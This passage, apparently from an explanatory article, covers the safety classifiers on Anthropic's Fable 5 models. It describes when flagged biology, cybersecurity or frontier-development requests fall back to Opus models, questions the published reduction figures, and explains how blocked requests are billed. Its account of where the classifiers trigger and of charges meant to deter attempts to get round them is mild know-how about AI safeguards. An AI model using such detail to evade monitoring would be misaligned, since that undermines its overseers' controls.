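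In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about health and biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Requests with both helpful and harmful uses, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still triggered a fallback, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 suitable for professional biology research or drug development. The fallback model for these requests was now Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8.

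The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old one caused 100 fallbacks a day, 10 of them for harmful requests. An 85% cut leaves 15 fallbacks. Those could be for all 10 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, or for 10 harmless requests and only 5 harmful ones, with the other 5 harmful requests missed. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate.

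Anthropic's later description of the same result is also narrower. In August, it announced an 85% reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* gave 85% as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures would agree only if nearly all the fallbacks came from elementary questions.

### Changes up to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, which its predecessor had often refused to do. The classifier no longer had to stop those requests, so the 60% figure overstates the improvement in its accuracy. Requests for penetration testing, exploit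 generation and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to an Opus model.

Anthropic faced commercial pressure to make these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

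The safeguards still measurably reduced performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted security specialists and life scientists. Using classifiers instead of retraining lets it give each group different permissions with a single set of weights.

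Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the same basic system. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists its current behaviour:

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Much of it falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier language-model development | Falls back to Opus 5 |
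| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Refusal, with no fallback |

Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity, even though Fable can help with routine tasks. The frontier-development restriction, which covers subjects such as distributed training and chip design, also remains, but users can see when it applies.

A single false positive can affect more than one answer. After a fallback in the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and Fable may then flag the original request again because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message.

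Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which use a probe followed by a second model, like Anthropic's earlier cascade, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on the launch. Biology questions do not trigger a fallback in Opus 5, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in that field.

### Paying for a blocked answer

A classifier can stop a request before Fable writes anything or partway through the answer, and the timing affects the bill. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026).

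By September the company had started charging for some blocked requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists biology, frontier development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning as the categories that carry a charge. Cybersecurity blocks remain free if they come before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives, but it gives no figures for them. The charge partly offsets the weakness of visible safeguards, since attackers now have to pay for each failed attempt in those categories, but biologists also have to pay when a harmless question triggers the classifier.

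If the block comes midway, Anthropic charges for the input and for whatever Fable had already written, whatever the category. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For a request with 20,000 input tokens, none of them stored from earlier, the charges for Fable's part would be:

| When the classifier blocks the request | Cybersecurity | Biology |
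|---|---|---|
| Before any output | $0 | $0.16 |
| After 500 output tokens | $0.18 | $0.18 |

If the request then falls back to Opus, the user also pays for that answer at Opus's rates. Switching models would normally add a charge for storing the conversation again, but Anthropic gives a credit to cover it.

If the developer streams the answer, the user has already seen the 500 tokens, and Opus continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the system discards the tokens before anyone sees them and Opus starts again, but the developer still pays for them.
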